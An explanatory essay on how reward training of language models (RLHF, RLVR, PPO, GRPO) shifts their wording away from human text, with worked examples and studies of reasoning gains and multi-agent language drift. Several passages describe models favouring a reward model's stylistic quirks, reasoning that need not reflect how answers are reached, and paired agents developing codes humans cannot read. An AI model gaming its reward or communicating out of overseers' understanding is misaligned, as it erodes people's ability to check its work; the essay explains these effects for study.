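# How Reward Training Changes the Language of AI Models, and Why Their Output Drifts from Human Text

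## Learning from examples and learning from reward

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far. It writes by repeatedly drawing a word from those probabilities. Developers train such models in two ways. In imitation, the model learns to predict existing text, most of it written by people. In reinforcement learning, or reward training, the model writes its own text, which is scored, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The leading models of 2026 are trained by imitation first, then by reinforcement learning. Reward training can make a model's answers, and the reasoning it writes before them, less like the human text it first learned from. Researchers call this language drift.

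*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which Meta trained only to predict text, names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida that year, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in a gambling law, a convention on plant varieties, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on a Llama 3.1 model with further training that included reward, uses two sentences to say that Bush was president and give the dates of his two terms.

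The base model rambles because it reproduces a pattern from the web, where pages containing a phrase like that often run on into lists of dates and events. The comparison also slightly overstates the effect of reward training, because Tülu 3 had already been trained to imitate about a million example answers, and Lambert credits that kind of imitation with getting a model to answer questions at all.

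### Predicting what people write

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. Training lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which for a text of T tokens is

loss = −[log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token T | all earlier tokens)]

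Suppose the next word in a person's text was "however". If the model had given that word a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Imitation training therefore penalises a model most for giving low probability to words that people write. Over many texts, the model minimises its average loss by matching the frequencies in human writing. If writers continue a phrase with "however" three times in ten, the best probability to give it is 0.3. The loss does not measure whether the word is true or helpful.

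This teaches a base model to continue text well, but leaves it bad at following requests. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further by imitation, on example texts chosen to show the behaviour developers want. The loss is the same, except that developers normally exclude the prompt's tokens from it so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions.

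A language model can be seen as a rule that gives each possible text a probability, given a prompt. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a rule a policy. A base model is already a policy, and all later training adjusts it.

### Trying things and keeping what works

Reward training repeats a short cycle in which nobody supplies a correct text. The model receives a prompt and writes a complete text, called a rollout. Some procedure then gives the rollout a number, called the reward. An update formula adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more probable and low-reward rollouts less probable.

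The idea of learning from reward is older than computers. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike studied how cats learn to get out of closed boxes, and from this work he formulated the law of effect. His *Animal Intelligence* (1911) says that responses closely followed by satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation", while discomfort weakens the connection. As the psychologist Hearst describes it, Thorndike thought this process was mechanical, with the effect stamping the response in or out without the animal coming to expect anything. The word "reinforcement" entered the study of learning almost forty years later, through the English translation of Ivan Pavlov's work on dogs, according to *Of Mice, Men, and Machines* from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. In the 1970s A. Harry Klopf, who had trained in neurophysiology, proposed that single neurons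 change their connections by a similar law. His idea prompted a project at the University of Massachusetts, where Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed trial-and-error learning into a branch of computer science with its own mathematics. Their learner is not told which actions to take and has to discover by trying which ones bring the most reward.

Thorndike also applied his law to speech. He doubted that infants learn to talk by direct imitation. He argued that a child babbles, and the people around it reward the sounds they accept as words. On this account, a sound that listeners accept earns the same reward whether or not it is well pronounced. That consequence matters for machines, even if the account is wrong about children.

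### A whole text or a single number

A teacher's worked solution to 17 × 24 might read "17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 4 is 68, and together they make 408." A model trained to imitate this solution is penalized for giving a low probability to any of its tokens, including "together". Reward training could instead use a program that returns 1 if the final answer is 408 and 0 if not. The teacher's sentence would earn 1, but so would "340 68 408", the same working in Finnish, or a page of irrelevant remarks with 408 at the end. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't constrain features of the text that don't affect that answer.

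A feature is "free" if the reward does not directly depend on it. A free feature may stay the same, or it may change because it happens to accompany success or makes success more likely. The most important case is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because developers often reward only the answer.

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) study a toy learner that moves along a row of ten positions with a reward at the right-hand end. It also has two "thought states", and switching between them takes a step but earns no reward and doesn't move it. The starting policy walks the wrong way in one thought state and the right way in the other. After one round of improvement, the learner in the bad state switches first and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it stops switching when the goal is near,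 and after ten it walks straight there without "thinking", because switching delays the reward and delayed rewards are discounted. Hanna and Corrado prove that an improvement step introduces a thought action only if the existing policy does better from the thought state it leads to. Thinking therefore depends on what the starting policy contains. A language model working on hard mathematics is presumably far from the stage at which thinking stops helping, but the example illustrates that reward preserves reasoning only for its usefulness.

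### Where the reward comes from

Some tasks have no answer key. Nobody can write a program that recognises a kind reply or a clear summary, so developers turn to human judgement, and since people cannot read millions of rollouts, they train a model to stand in for them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the standard version takes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B to be

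P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead to an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. Once trained, the reward model can score any rollout.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set the pattern for this method with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Labelers wrote demonstrations for SFT and then ranked outputs, and OpenAI trained the reward model on those rankings. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that its labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training,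 and OpenAI thought it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

Still, the score predicts what people would choose, which is not the same as what is good for them. Thorndike noticed something similar in animals, which find overeating and alcohol satisfying even though neither does them any good.

When a task's answers can be checked automatically, developers can do without human judges. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on such a check, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem or running tests on a piece of code. Lambert and his colleagues coined the name in their 2024 work on Tülu 3. In RLHF, the reward model scores the whole answer, so tone and layout can affect the score, and the policy's style shifts towards whatever scores well. If an RLVR check covers only the final number, tone and layout have no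 effect on the reward.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

To say that a model has drifted, one needs a fixed point and a measure. The fixed point is the reference model, a saved copy of the model as it stood before reward training. The measure is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome) × log[P(outcome) / Q(outcome)]

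The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It depends on which distribution comes first, so it is not an ordinary distance. Suppose people answer a certain question in prose half the time and with a list half the time, while a trained model uses prose 99 times in 100.

- With people first: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.61 nats.
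- With the model first: 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.64 nats.

If the model stopped using lists, the people-first figure would become infinite, while the model-first figure would rise only to 0.69. Imitation minimizes the people-first divergence, because the average cross-entropy loss equals that divergence plus a constant that the model cannot change. A model that imitates must therefore keep some probability on everything people do.

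Reward training commonly uses the model-first direction of KL divergence. Developers subtract β × KL(policy‖reference) from the reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is relatively small when the policy drops one of two common habits, but large when it adopts something the reference model hardly ever writes. For example, if the reference model used prose 99 times in 100 and lists otherwise, and the policy now split evenly between the two, the KL divergence would be 1.61 nats before multiplying by β.

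Lambert derives the policy that would strike the best possible balance between reward and penalty. It gives each text a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × e^(reward / β)

In the ideal case, two texts with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, so training would not shift wording that the reward ignores. Real training is not guaranteed to reach this ideal, and when β is small, even modest differences in reward outweigh the reference model's odds. At β = 0.1, a reward half a point higher than another text's multiplies a text's relative odds by about 148.

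Reward training often seems to move a model less far from its starting point than imitation does. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which reinforcement learning left the model closer to the original, measured by KL divergence, than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did at the same level of success on a new task. Reinforcement learning updates the model on text it generated itself, to which it already assigned fairly high probability, while the example texts used in SFT can be arbitrarily far from what the model would write. However, in reward training no example determines what the model moves towards.

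### Both kinds of training in 2026

Current recipes combine learning from examples with learning from reward. In the September 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert describes a pattern first documented for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Developers start with general SFT, then train separate specialist models for different domains, each with more SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, and finally merge the specialists into one model. Kimi K3 draws on nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each draw on more than ten. The merging step, on-policy distillation, has elements of both methods. The student model writes its own rollouts, as in reward training, but a teacher model supplies target probabilities for every token, as in imitation. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), on a small model designed to run on a user's own device, lists SFT, on-policy distillation and then reinforcement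 learning on a mixture of reward models, automatic checks and success at tasks. Lambert says that ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, and that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details.

Reward training has grown as a share of training compute. DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous in 2025, used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Lambert describes a steep rise in post-training compute since then.

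Imitation can also move a model away from human text, because the example answers for SFT now come largely from other models. Tülu 3 learned from a mostly synthetic set that drew on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the company Writer built by training an existing open model further with only SFT, on machine-written records of agents completing tasks. Such a model can pick up habits that an earlier model got from reward training, even when its own last stage includes none.

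## How a reward changes what the model writes next

Most update formulas used in reward training derive from REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the mathematical result behind REINFORCE as the basis for almost every later method of this kind.

### From a reward to an update

Let p(y) be the probability that the policy writes the text y, and r(y) the reward for that text. Training tries to raise the average reward:

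J = sum over all texts of p(y) × r(y)

The gradient of J is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast J would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving each parameter a small step in proportion to its number raises J. The reward for a given text doesn't depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities change:

gradient of J = sum over all texts of r(y) × gradient of p(y)

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible texts. Calculus offers a way round. The gradient of log p(y) equals the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y), so p(y) × gradient of log p(y) can stand in for the gradient of p(y):

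gradient of J = sum over all texts of p(y) × r(y) × gradient of log p(y)

Each text now counts in proportion to its probability, which is also how often the policy writes it, so a batch of rollouts is enough to estimate the gradient. In this method, called REINFORCE, the developers' software multiplies the gradient of each rollout's log-probability by its reward, then averages the results over the batch. This average is an unbiased estimate of the true gradient.

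The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A positive reward therefore raises the probability of every token in the rollout, given the tokens before it. Imitation (SFT) does the same for the tokens of an example text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes both as a single formula. They differ in who wrote the text and how much weight it gets. SFT gives every example a weight of 1, while reinforcement learning sets the weight from the reward.

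### Better or worse than usual

If a reward model gives every rollout either 10 or 11, plain REINFORCE would raise the probability of all of them, with only a slightly larger push for the better ones. Large random variation in the updates would obscure that difference. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, fixes this, and the reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. With a baseline of 10.5, the better rollouts have an advantage of +0.5 and the worse ones −0.5.

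Subtracting a baseline makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it. The probabilities of all texts always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and multiplying that sum by a constant baseline still gives zero.

A small example shows how an advantage affects wording. Imagine a model that can give just three replies to a question. One is plain and correct, one is correct but opens with a verbal tic such as "Great question!", and one is wrong. The reward is 1 for the plain reply, 1.1 for the one with the tic, because the reward model slightly favours it, and 0 for the wrong one. The model holds a score for each reply, and a reply's probability is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all three. The gradient of the average reward with respect to a reply's score then works out as

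probability × (reward − average reward)

| Reply | Reward | Probability early on | Gradient early on | Probability later | Gradient later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 1 | 0.5 | +0.195 | 0.8 | −0.016 |
| Correct, with tic | 1.1 | 0.1 | +0.049 | 0.2 | +0.016 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.4 | −0.244 | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, the average reward is 0.61. Both correct replies score above it and become more likely, and the plain one gains the most because it is already common. Anyone watching the training at this stage would see the model learning to answer correctly, and the plain reply increasing its lead over the one with the tic.

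The later columns show the case where wrong replies have disappeared and the two correct ones split 0.8 to 0.2. The average reward is now 1.02, which is more than the plain reply earns, so the plain reply's score falls and the tic's rises. The direction is the same for any other split, because the push equals the product of the two probabilities times the reward gap of 0.1. If training continues, the model ends up using the tic nearly always, even though the preference for it was too weak to matter while the model was still making mistakes.

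A real model uses the same parameters for all its text, rather than a separate score for each reply, so training that makes a phrase more likely in one kind of answer can also make it more likely in others.

### Limiting the size of a step

Writing rollouts takes a lot of computing, so developers want several update steps out of each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch, and the REINFORCE estimate stops being exact. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeated steps on the same data often change the policy destructively. Their method, PPO, tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability at the time the model wrote the batch. It then maximises the average over tokens of the smaller of two quantities:

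- ratio × advantage
- (ratio, clipped to stay between 0.8 and 1.2) × advantage

If a token has probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.08. When the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the objective uses the unclipped term because it is smaller than the clipped one, so the update can still correct the mistake.

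Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robots, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without any limit, the average score was −0.39, because training made one robot perform worse than a random policy. With clipping at 0.2, the average was 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74.

Because the limit is a ratio, a common token's probability can rise much more in one batch than a rare one's. A token with probability 0.5 can reach 0.6 before the incentive stops, while one at 0.001 can reach only 0.0012. Clipping slows changes in wording but does not prevent them, because these gains compound. If the rare token's probability grew by a fifth per batch, it would reach 0.5 after about 34 batches.

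### Comparing rollouts within a group

PPO normally gets its baseline from a value function, a second network that learns to predict the reward to come from the text so far. For language models this is awkward. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the value function is typically about as large as the policy itself, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a score. The paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value function. The model writes a group of rollouts for the same question, 64 of them in DeepSeek's experiments, and each is compared with the rest:

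advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

As Lambert points out, this saves memory, because training needs only the policy and the reference model and not a third large network.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make the update push as hard towards a stylistic tic as towards a correct answer. Suppose one of four rollouts is correct, and the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.433, and the advantages are about −0.58 for each wrong rollout and +1.73 for the correct one. Now suppose all four rollouts are correct but one has the tic, and the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1.1. The average is 1.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0433. The advantages are again about −0.58 and +1.73, even though the gap in rewards is a tenth as large.

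This can't happen when the reward is always 0 or 1, because four correct rollouts then get the same reward and each has an advantage of zero. It can happen whenever developers add a graded style score to an automatic check.

Researchers have produced many variants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists PPO, GRPO and RLOO as objectives for training reasoning models. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Others in use include DAPO, GSPO, Reinforce++ and ReMax. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces GRPO's arithmetic average over tokens with a geometric one, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) removes PPO's clipping. The variants differ in how they set the baseline and limit the size of each update, but all raise the probability of text that did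 better than expected.

### Which words earned the reward?

A rollout may contain thousands of tokens but receive a single reward at the end. Working out which tokens contributed to that reward is called credit assignment. The usual form of GRPO does not solve this problem. It gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether the token belongs to the step that solved the task, a mistaken approach the model later abandoned, or a filler phrase.

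Suppose a model writes eight solutions and four are correct. The correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If "Hmm" appears in three correct solutions and one wrong one, training raises its probability three times and lowers it once. If the word is unrelated to success, these changes should roughly cancel over many batches. They may still leave it more or less common than before, because the reward does not correct this drift, though a KL penalty would. If the word is correlated with success, it keeps becoming more common. For example, the model may tend to write "Hmm" just before it checks its work. The checking earns the reward, but "Hmm" gets the same credit because it is in the same rollout.

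GRPO's original formula also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so it penalises each token less in a long wrong solution than in a short one. With the same advantage, each token in a wrong solution of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 100 tokens.

One remedy is to have a reward model rate each step of the reasoning, which *DeepSeekMath* calls process supervision. In its version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised ratings for its own step and the steps after it. This did better than scoring only the outcome, but it depends on a model that can judge steps reliably. Most RLVR scores only the answer, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes from its experiments that such rewards alone can't ensure that the written reasoning affects the answer or lets a reader check it.

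### Only sampled text can be reinforced

Reward training works only on text the model itself writes, while imitation can train it on sentences it would never have written. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 8 rollouts has a 0.8% chance of containing a correct one, and a group of 64 has about a 6% chance. In all the other groups, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the advantages are also 0 when every rollout succeeds. Its training procedure stores rollouts with nonzero advantages and updates the model only when it has collected enough of them.

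The starting policy therefore limits what a model can learn through reward training, much as it determined whether Hanna and Corrado's toy learner would take up "thinking". Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about how tight this limit is for large language models. Some argue that reward training mostly makes behaviour the model already shows more frequent, which is called sharpening. Others argue that it can produce solutions the model could not reach before.

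### Sharpening or discovery

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k for large k measures what the model can do at all. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128.

*DeepSeekMath* had already found a hint of sharpening, because reinforcement learning improved the answer that most of a model's attempts agreed on, but not pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the case on a larger scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a best-paper runner-up at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They compared models from several families, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

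On pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, the trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. In a separate experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% over one training run, while pass@256 fell. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, gave nearly the same result. Their pass@1 scores all stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, with a gap of 43.9 points for GRPO and 42.6 for RLOO, the best of the six.

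A base model given hundreds of attempts could get some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems that each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves crossed in the same way for programming, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were among the texts the base model was most likely to write, but they checked this on only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the curves.

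Distillation, in which a model imitates the reasoning of a stronger one, instead raised the curve above the base model's at both small and large k. This fits the mechanism, since the stronger model's examples contain text that the weaker model would rarely or never have sampled.

Later work has found exceptions. Liu and colleagues argue in their ProRL paper (2025) that prolonged training can push a model past its starting limits. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues acknowledge evidence that longer, carefully controlled runs expand what a model can solve. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on several domains at once. On AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the curves crossed for the model with 7 billion parameters, as Yue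 and colleagues would predict, but the trained model with 32 billion stayed ahead throughout. Both results need caution because pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings, according to the same paper.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counted the problems that models became able to solve after RLVR and those they could no longer solve. Across the models examined, the losses outnumbered the gains at the sampling budgets used. Because there were some gains, it is too strong to say that reward training finds nothing new.

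Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training makes the model better at small sub-tasks it can already do, and that these combine into chains of reasoning the base model did not produce. Arithmetic shows why this is plausible. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the chain about once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds about once in three. This is sharpening if the test is whether the model had any chance of solving the problem before training, but it may be a new ability if the test is whether the model can solve it in a realistic number of attempts.

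Cai and colleagues tried to get past this limit. They sampled each problem up to 256 times to find those at or just beyond the edge of what a model could solve, trained the model to imitate a few of a teacher's solutions to such problems, and then ran ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, the average pass@256 over five models and three benchmarks was 9.8 points above the base models. With GRPO but no teacher, it was 0.5 points below. The teacher supplied solutions that sampling had failed to find, so the gain doesn't count against the claim that reward alone mostly sharpens what a model can already do.

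### A few words that change the rest

If reward training mostly selects among things the model could already write, it might change only a few places in the text. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO alone, without SFT. On 120 AIME problems, training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions from the base model, except where the two models' most probable next tokens differed. There they used the trained model's token. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. When they instead used the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening word, accuracy was only 14.7%. So the improvement depended on the trained model's particular tokens, not only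 on taking the most probable token instead of sampling.

The trained model always began its solutions with "Alright", as in "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model began in many different ways. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" was enough to raise its accuracy to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain from training. The word seems to steer the base model towards a kind of text in which it reasons better, so training would tend to favour it. It would be hard to tell from the finished solutions alone whether a word helped in this way or became common without improving accuracy.

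The experiment also suggests that "sharpening" must mean more than making the base model's likely texts even likelier. Zhang and colleagues tried a sampling method that does only that, with no reward involved. It raised scores by 2 to 4 points on an easier benchmark but gave no consistent gain on AIME. Reward training favours text that succeeds, which on hard problems is often not the model's most likely text.

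### Less variety

Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a policy's choices are. It is the average of −log p over the texts the policy writes, and it is zero for a model that always writes the same thing. In the example with three replies, entropy falls from 0.94 nats early on to 0.50 at the later stage, and it approaches zero as the tic takes over.

Some of that loss is the removal of wrong answers, but variety can also shrink among correct answers, even when they earn the same reward. If the reward for the tic drops from 1.1 to 1, matching the plain reply's, the early gradients are +0.20 for the plain reply and +0.04 for the reply with the tic. The plain reply gains five times as fast because the model writes it five times as often, and its lead grows as long as the model still writes some wrong replies. The ideal policy of the previous section would have kept the odds between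 the two correct replies unchanged. Gradient steps of this kind don't, so a phrasing can become dominant just because it was already more common.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. On average, 16 solutions from the base model had 15.6 different openings, while 16 from the trained model had 3.2. After training, "Wait" appeared about 5.7 times per solution, up from 0.3, and the solutions were twice as long.

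Wu and colleagues found that in some models, the choice of individual tokens became more uncertain on average after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), while the final answers became more alike. Token-level entropy, which measures this uncertainty, can therefore rise even as the answers become less varied, so a single entropy figure is hard to interpret.

Developers also can't restore what is missing just by adding randomness. Yue and colleagues sampled from a trained model at a higher temperature, a setting that evens out token probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

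However, the gain in accuracy may not require all of this loss. Zhang and colleagues' mixed text, which took 96% of its tokens from the base model, was nearly as accurate on a single attempt as the trained model's text. Given 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Running two models is too expensive for everyday use, but the comparison suggests that much of the narrowing in the trained model's text did not improve its accuracy.

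## Agents rewarded for being understood by a partner

Researchers have also trained programs, called agents, in pairs. One agent writes a message, the other acts on it, and both receive a reward if the action is right. The wording affects the reward only through the partner's action. If both agents are learning, they can change what words mean without losing reward.

Most experiments on pairs of agents date from 2017 to 2021 and used networks far smaller than current language models, so their results don't describe today's systems. The experiments are still useful because the games have a known right answer at each step, which let researchers measure exactly how far the language drifted.

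### Two objects and two signals

The simplest case is the signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees an object and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Both get the same reward, which depends on the object and the action but not on the signal.

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses a version with two objects. The sender sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The receiver then pushes a red or a blue button. Suppose the two shapes are equally common, and the reward is 1 for red after a triangle or blue after a square, and 0 otherwise. The sender and receiver earn the full reward if they both use the messages in their plain English sense. They also earn it if they both reverse the meanings, so that the sender writes "push blue"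 for a triangle and the receiver responds by pushing red.

Let s be the probability that the sender picks the correct English signal, and r the probability that the receiver does what the signal means in English. The pair succeeds if both follow English or both reverse it, so the average reward is

J = s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − r)

The gradient of J is 2r − 1 with respect to s, and 2s − 1 with respect to r. Each agent therefore moves towards English only while its partner follows English more than half the time. The two gradients add up to 2(s + r) − 2, so s + r rises when it is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. Jacob and colleagues prove that when s + r starts below 1, training in very small steps ends in the reverse code.

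A receiver that understands English fairly well (r = 0.7) and a sender that mostly gets it wrong (s = 0.2) earn an average reward of 0.38. The gradients are +0.4 for the sender and −0.6 for the receiver, so the receiver unlearns English faster than the sender learns it. Both probabilities end at 0 and the reward reaches 1. If the sender had started at 0.4, s + r would have been 1.1 and the pair would have settled on English, with the same final reward.

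### Codes invented from scratch

Agents that start with random parameters, and so with no knowledge of English, do learn to communicate, but their codes resemble human language only in some respects. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2018) reported compositional codes, in which parts of a message stood for parts of its content. According to Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, the agents in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur and colleagues, 2017) did not follow the compositional patterns of human language. Other invented codes lack the human tendency to make frequent words short. The details of the experiment seem to matter a good deal, since a reward for being understood doesn't determine how a code should be built.

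Lazaridou and colleagues also tested whether people could understand such a code. A speaker agent saw two cartoon scenes and had to describe one so that a listener agent could pick it out. Each message was ten symbols long, drawn from a set of 100 meaningless symbols. After training together, the two agents succeeded on 98% of difficult pairs of scenes. Human listeners who received the same messages were right half the time, no better than guessing.

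### Starting from English

Imitating human text first does not prevent this. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents on human negotiations and then rewarded them for the deals they reached, and the agents' wording soon diverged from English. The reward depended on the deal and not on the English, so drift was to be expected, as later researchers noted. Lewis and his colleagues wanted agents that could bargain with people, so they addressed the problem by training one agent against a partner whose parameters stayed fixed. Press reports exaggerated the episode into a story about engineers hurriedly shutting down two chatbots that had invented a secret language.

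Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game to measure the effect. A sender translates a French picture caption into English, and a receiver translates that English into German. Both first learned from human translations of talks. During the game, the sender learns by REINFORCE, and its reward is the log-probability that the receiver gives to the correct German caption. The receiver learns by imitating the correct German. The reward does not directly measure the quality of the English, so Lee and colleagues compared the sender's English with human English captions for the same pictures. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words and short phrases of a translation match a human one.

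| Training in the game | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, task and picture-matching rewards | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, task and fluency rewards | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, all three rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. The drift contributed little to the German gain, since training the receiver with a frozen sender gave 6 of those 8 points and left the English unchanged.

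The task reward made the sender use the most common English words much less, which flattened its distribution of words. When a human translation contained "to", the sender produced it only 22% of the time, compared with 38% for nouns. Lee and colleagues suggest that common words do little to distinguish one caption from another, and that the receiver can supply the German grammar without seeing it in the English. Messages also became repetitive, even with a length cap that limited this. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, one sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated the last word several times. The receiver still produced a German sentence about an older man. Another pair used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child". No training text linked the two words, so the agents had learned this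 meaning from each other.

The fluency reward was the log-probability of the English message under a separate language model. It restored much of the grammar, and the sender now produced "to" 55% of the time. But the language model received only the English message, so a fluent but inaccurate sentence could score as well as an accurate one. Lee and colleagues give the extreme hypothetical of a sender that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" and writes that democracy is a political system. The actual losses were milder. The sender reproduced 21% of adjectives, down from 32% with the task reward alone. In the sentence about the old man, it no longer described his jacket as black, and it added stray quotation marks at the end because they are common in language models' training text.

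Lee and colleagues used visual grounding to preserve meaning, adding a reward for messages that fitted the picture, as scored by a model that matches captions to photographs. The sender now reproduced 33% of adjectives and described the jacket as black again, and they found no swaps like "punk" for "child". Without the fluency reward, grounding did little for the English, since a jumble of the right words can match a picture. With both rewards, and a fluency model trained on picture captions instead of Wikipedia, English BLEU reached 26.24, almost its starting level.

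The German translations were also best with the added rewards, so in this game the drift did not help with the task. Lee and colleagues think the added rewards helped by narrowing the range of codes the agents had to search.

### Grammar, meaning and use

Lazaridou and colleagues divide language drift into three types. Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. For example, one of their speakers described a scene with "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. In semantic drift, the grammar stays intact but words lose their usual meanings. Another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" because it had come to use "tree" for the ground.

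Pragmatic drift can occur even if a message is fluent and true. One speaker described its target scene with "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a human listener could only guess. The agent listener had trained with the speaker and picked the right one. It responded to the phrase as if it meant something narrower, perhaps that Mike had a yellow hat, or something about the image's brightness that no person would think of.

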